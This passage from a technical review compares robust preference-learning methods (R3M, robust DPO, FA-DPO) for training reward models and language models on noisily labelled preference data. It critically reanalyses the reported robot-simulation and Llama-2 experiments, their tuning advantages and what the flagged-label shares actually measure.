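The subtracted part cancels the effect of the flips on average, so the expected loss on noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. Xu and colleagues show that this adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every label, including the wrong ones. To see why this still works, suppose every careful annotator prefers the first of two answers, the model already favours it by a margin of 4, and 10% of the labels are flipped. The net pull below is 0.9 times the pull of a correct label minus 0.1 times that of a flipped one.

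| Method | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.082 |
| R3M, λ = 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.750 | −0.059 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.100 | +0.006 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.143 | 1.107 | +0.018 |

Cross-entropy pushes the correct margin down, and R3M at λ = 0.75 does the same slightly less strongly. Robust DPO restores the pull that clean labels would have had, but only if the developers know ε. If they set it to 0.2 by mistake, the net pull becomes 0.185, which is ten times too strong.

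The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of a language model's training labels at random and gave robust DPO the true rate. The model trained with robust DPO gave better answers than one trained on clean labels 45.3% of the time on average, compared with 40.7% for plain DPO. When Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the answers, robust DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO on Llama-3.1-8B.

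### FA-DPO and errors with a pattern

FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, rejects both the single flip rate and R3M's sparsity assumption. It treats labelling as two stages. The annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the observed label a probability p. Then something external, such as distraction or tampering, flips the label with a probability ε that varies from pair to pair. The loss is

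−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

A logistic regression predicts ε from the two answers' implicit rewards, lengths and perplexities (a measure of improbability). For each of the three, it uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. When ε is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. When ε is one half, the label has no effect, and above one half, the loss trains the model toward the opposite preference.

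Xu and colleagues prove that the loss has the same minimiser as DPO on clean labels if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are right. Each result assumes that the other model is already accurate, and neither is at the start of training. FA-DPO therefore uses what the language model has learned early on to train the flip model before alternating between training the two. With 20% of the labels flipped in HH_Golden, a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers differ widely, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

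The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after Xu and colleagues had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. With 40% of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results on clean test data:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.96 | 56.10 |
| Robust DPO | 63.99 | 55.90 |
| ROPO, which down-weights suspect pairs | 66.59 | 50.25 |
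| FA-DPO | 78.87 | 68.50 |

FA-DPO's accuracy was 78.80% with 20% of labels flipped, so doubling the errors did not reduce it. This is less surprising given how Xu and colleagues made the errors. They built a random logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair to which the model gave a probability above 0.8. The flips therefore followed a fixed rule, and a method that learns the rule can undo most of them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting FA-DPO see only the length features, but real annotators are still unlikely to err so predictably. The experiment doesn't show how R3M would have done, because R3M was not among the baselines.

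R3M has a practical advantage because it needs neither a flip rate nor a list of features, and developers rarely know either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that methods that estimate flip probabilities are brittle in reward modelling, where the data have many dimensions and the true probabilities are hard to identify. R3M also allows for labels that someone has flipped deliberately, because its perturbations can be arbitrary, whereas robust DPO's correction is unbiased only when the flips are random.

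Not relying on features is a disadvantage when errors cluster. Suppose the household-robot annotators, who reward speed and overlook damage, mislabel 60 of every 100 pairs where speed and safety conflict. If the reward model treats these pairs alike, cross-entropy gives the wrong answer a margin of log(60/40), or 0.41. At λ = 0.75, R3M gives the same margin, because no label is implausible enough to flag. At λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it flags the 40 correct labels and caps their influence on the reward model, which raises the wrong answer's margin to 0.69 and 2.64 respectively.

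## What the experiments on robots and language models found

The theorem shows no advantage over ordinary RLHF, so the evidence for R3M's advantage has to come from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where they knew the true reward, and on a language model, where they didn't. R3M did better than the standard loss in nearly every comparison. But the gains are less certain than the paper suggests, and it is doubtful that they come from finding wrong labels.

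### Robots with simulated annotators

The robot experiments used HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, three robots simulated in PyBullet that learn to move. Each task has its own reward function, so a program could replace the human annotator and make errors of a chosen kind. In each round of training, the robot moved, the program labelled pairs of movements, a small neural network learned a reward from the labels, and PPO trained the robot's policy to increase that reward. Each run lasted 2 million time steps, with 10 random seeds per setting. The only baseline was the same procedure with the cross-entropy loss, so these experiments don't show how R3M compares with filtering or with other robust losses.

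The simulated annotators erred in three ways:

- The stochastic annotator picks the better movement with probability σ(d/τ), where d is the true difference in reward. With d = 2, it is right 88% of the time at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 2 and 66% at τ = 3.
- The myopic annotator gives recent moments more weight. Each step counts γ times as much as the next one, so in a movement of 16 steps the last step carries 70% of the weight at γ = 0.3 and 30% at γ = 0.7.
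- The irrational annotator gets the clearest cases wrong. In each batch of 64 pairs, the program flips the labels with the largest true differences: 4 labels at p = 1/3, 8 at p = 1/2 and 16 at p = 2/3.

The score is the robot's average return divided by the return from training on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the robot did as well learning from labels as it did training on the true reward. The table gives six of the 27 settings, with standard deviations across seeds and the λ that Bukharin and colleagues selected.

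| Robot | Errors | Cross-entropy | R3M | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Stochastic, τ = 2 | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Hopper | Stochastic, τ = 2 | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Myopic, γ = 0.3 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.4 |
| Ant | Irrational, 12.5% flipped | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Irrational, 6.25% flipped | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.8 |
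| HalfCheetah | Irrational, 25% flipped | 0.09 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.5 |

R3M had the higher average in every test except HalfCheetah with 6.25% of labels flipped. With 25% flipped, both methods failed on HalfCheetah, which is unsurprising because the program had reversed the most informative pairs. Bukharin and colleagues say the number of irrational errors grows more slowly than the number of pairs, as their theorem assumes. But the batch size is fixed, so the share of wrong labels stays the same however many pairs there are.

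The spreads often overlap, but a difference between averages can still be reliable, because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. On Hopper at τ = 2, the gain of 0.24 is about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. On Ant at τ = 2, the gain of 0.18 is only about 1.6 standard errors. The difference in spread on Ant is more striking. Some cross-entropy runs must have gone badly, while the R3M runs were all fairly close to one another.

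R3M had more chances to do well, so its 26 wins out of 27 are not the overwhelming evidence they would be if the comparisons were fair. For Ant and HalfCheetah, Bukharin and colleagues tuned the number of training epochs and the learning rate over three values each, giving nine combinations. R3M also had nine values of λ, for up to 81 combinations. They then selected the best policy by its returns, the same quantity they report. If every combination were equally good and the results differed only by independent chance, the best of 81 would beat the best of nine by about 0.9 standard errors on average. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, that difference is 0.09, which is half the gain on Ant. It seems too small to explain the gain on Hopper, so R3M probably does help, but by less than the gains in the table.

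### Are the robot gains due to finding outliers?

The largest gains in the table come from the stochastic annotator, whose errors are not sparse outliers. Its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the true reward divided by τ. At τ = 1, every true perturbation is zero and R3M has nothing to correct. At higher τ, the annotator's choices are more random, but cross-entropy is still the right loss for recovering the reward up to scale. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations may not be sparse, and take the results as evidence that R3M works even when its assumptions don't hold.

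The selected values of λ also fit poorly with the idea that only a few labels are outliers. In 15 of the 27 settings, λ was below 0.5, where R3M flags even some pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label. In seven settings it was 0.1, the lowest value tested. λ also did not follow the amount of corruption. With the myopic annotator, each of the three robots had its lowest λ, and therefore its strictest cap, at γ = 0.7, where the annotator is least short-sighted.

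So the cap seems to help for some other reason. A larger reward scale accounted for most of the benefit in the linear simulation by Luo and colleagues, but it probably doesn't explain the benefit here, because PPO standardised its learning signal and there was no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Perhaps the cap makes training steadier when many labels are nearly random. A comparison with other losses that limit each label's influence could have tested this.

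On HalfCheetah with the myopic annotator at γ = 0.3, R3M raised the score from 0.69 to 0.79. This result does not settle whether R3M can handle other errors that follow a pattern. The reward network scores each time step separately, with no information about whether the step came early or late in the movement, so the annotator's bias affects it much like random noise. A preference for speed over safety would be harder to correct for, because speed is visible in the movements and the network could learn to reward it.

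Bukharin and colleagues also checked the flags against the true rewards. Under one setting of each error model, wrong labels were much more common among flagged pairs than among the rest, which is good evidence that the flags help identify wrong labels. However, an ordinary reward model's margins could be used to flag pairs in the same way, and they did not test whether R3M's margins separate right from wrong labels any better.

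### Llama-2 on dialogues and summaries

The language experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and two datasets labelled by people. One was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) collection of more than 170,000 dialogues, and the other was TL;DR, which contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then trained it on the preference pairs with R3M-DPO or a competing method. Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from early 2024, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 800 test prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if Claude chose it both times.

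| Method | Dialogues, win rate (%) | Summaries, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R3M-DPO | 63.5 ± 3.23 | 62.29 ± 0.19 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.58 ± 1.46 | 59.5 ± 0.45 |
| DPO | 57.2 ± 3.93 | 59.95 ± 1.01 |
| Data filtering | 53.33 ± 0.72 | 63.20 ± 0.69 |
| IPO | 53.62 ± 2.01 | 51.91 ± 1.63 |

SLiC-HF and IPO are other ways to train on preference pairs. Data filtering means training with DPO, dropping the pairs with low learned margins, and training again from scratch, which takes twice as much computation as R3M-DPO.

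Bukharin and colleagues write that R3M "significantly outperforms" every baseline except data filtering on summaries. The results don't support this for SLiC-HF on dialogues, where the gap is 0.9 points and R3M-DPO's own spread is 3.2. They also report a winning score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. SLiC-HF scores slightly higher than R3M-DPO on dialogues, at 1.507 against 1.506, and R3M-DPO scores slightly higher than filtering on summaries, at 1.504 against 1.500. Both comparisons are ties for practical purposes. The tie with SLiC-HF makes sense, because SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, which gives the same weight to every label that the model contradicts, however badly. R3M does the same for flagged pairs.

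The comparison with DPO is more favourable, with R3M-DPO ahead by 6.3 points on dialogues and 2.3 on summaries. In the preprint, which gives one figure per method without spreads, the leads are 4.3 and 4.4 points. Both versions therefore favour R3M-DPO, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper describes its ± figures as confidence intervals over three seeds but doesn't give the confidence level. If they are standard deviations, the lead on dialogues is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs per method. The ± figures also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. With 800 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, far more than the ±0.19 reported for R3M-DPO on summaries.

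The prompt for judging dialogues is also inconsistent. It asks Claude, the judge, which answer is "more helpful and harmless", but ends by asking only which is more helpful. When a user requests something dangerous, those questions can have opposite answers. Win rate is still a better test than accuracy on held-out labels. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues on UltraFeedback with flipped labels, DPO predicted clean preferences more accurately than their own method, 65.7% against 62.4% on average, yet DPO's answers won less often.

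Bukharin and colleagues also flipped 10% and 20% of the training labels at random. R3M-DPO scored higher than DPO at both levels on both tasks, and its lead on summaries was larger with flipped labels than without. The dialogue scores in their plot lie between about 1.49 and 1.54, but DPO averaged only 1.356 over three seeds on unflipped dialogues, so the plot probably shows single runs. The narrow range also suggests that randomly flipping 20% of the labels did little harm to plain DPO on dialogues and so left little room for R3M to improve on it.

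Finally, they varied λ and found that values near the selected ones also beat the baseline. This suggests λ doesn't need very precise tuning, at least within the ranges they tried. For language, the ranges were 0.65 to 0.85 for summaries and 0.75 to 0.85 for dialogues, so the cap was always loose.

### What the flagged shares measure

R3M-DPO flagged 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that both datasets contain wrong labels and that the summary dataset may contain more. To support this, they had Claude 3 judge a sample of the training pairs, and its choices matched the human labels less often on the flagged pairs.

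This supports the method, since Claude had no access to the flags, but Claude's disagreement with an annotator doesn't prove that the annotator made an error. Two language models may share a preference, such as for a certain style of answer, that the annotators didn't have. A flag on which both models agree could then reflect that difference between people and models.

The shares of flagged labels are not error rates. Suppose all annotators are careful and, for every pair, 80% of them prefer the first answer. If the model has learned this correctly and λ is 0.75, R3M flags every label from the other 20%, because the model gives those labels a probability below 0.25. A dataset in which about half of the pairs were like this would produce the 10.8% even if no label was careless. R3M can also miss careless labels. If every pair is split 60 to 40, it flags nothing, even if half the annotators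 were guessing.

The share of flagged pairs also depends on λ, β and the length of training. At λ = 0.65, R3M-DPO flags a summary pair when its margin falls below −0.62, but at λ = 0.85 only when it falls below −1.73. Bukharin and colleagues list the values of λ and β that they tried, but not which combination produced each flagged share. The ninefold difference between the two datasets may therefore come partly from the settings.

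The 1.2% figure also casts doubt on the dialogue result. Every λ tried for dialogues was at least 0.75, so R3M reduced the pull of a flagged label by at most 0.25. If it flagged 1.2% of pairs, it lowered the average pull per pair by no more than 0.003, compared with an average of 0.5 at the start of training. It would be surprising if such a small change raised the win rate by six points. Chance and the extra tuning of λ are at least as plausible explanations. On summaries, R3M flagged nine times as many pairs and λ could be as low as 0.65, so the correction is large enough to take seriously. Data filtering also helped on summaries.

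*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published in May 2026, reports a much higher figure for the same dialogues. It used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of HH, more than thirty times R3M's share. But the paper counted 321,600 samples in HH, about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that it treated each answer as a separate example, labelled good if the annotator preferred it and bad otherwise. A preference label only records which answer the annotator preferred, so when both answers were good, one would still be labelled bad, and a classifier that correctly recognised it as good would contradict its label.

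Most of the 38.97% of HH that Cleanlab flagged probably comes from turning comparisons into absolute grades. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, where each answer has its own rating. People labelled both HelpSteer and HH, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between them.

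Better estimates are scarce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, but as a rule of thumb, not a measurement. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy did worse when its reward model was trained on a full dataset rather than only on the pairs classed as robust, which is indirect evidence that some pairs do harm. The harmful pairs need not be mislabeled, however, since ambiguous pairs also contributed less to the reward model. Measuring the error rate directly would require several careful people to relabel the same pairs, and they would still have to decide which disagreements count as errors.

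### Code, replications and later comparisons

Bukharin and colleagues wrote in the NeurIPS paper's checklist that they would release their code after the submission deadline. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public repository or independent replication. The checklist still lists one seed for the language experiments, but the results table lists three.

Later work on noisy preferences has mostly used methods other than R3M for comparison. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, a natural test for R3M, but compared their method with the plain Bradley-Terry model instead. Their other experiments included label smoothing, ensembles and two other kinds of reward model, but not R3M. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also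 omits R3M from its long list of baselines.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list of comparisons, with 20 other methods for learning from noisy labels, but it also leaves out R3M. One reason may be that the methods in *CleanRM* and the optimal-transport paper train on ratings of single answers, while R3M was designed for pairs. The *CleanRM* results do favour corrections that differ from label to label. When the researchers replaced the estimated error rate for each example with a single rate for the whole dataset, the share of variance explained on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. But they had generated errors whose probability varied from example to example, so a single rate was bound to fit badly. They also gave their method a small set of clean labels from which to learn the error rates, which R3M does not have.

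The nearest thing to an outside test is still the linear version of R3M that Luo and colleagues simulated.
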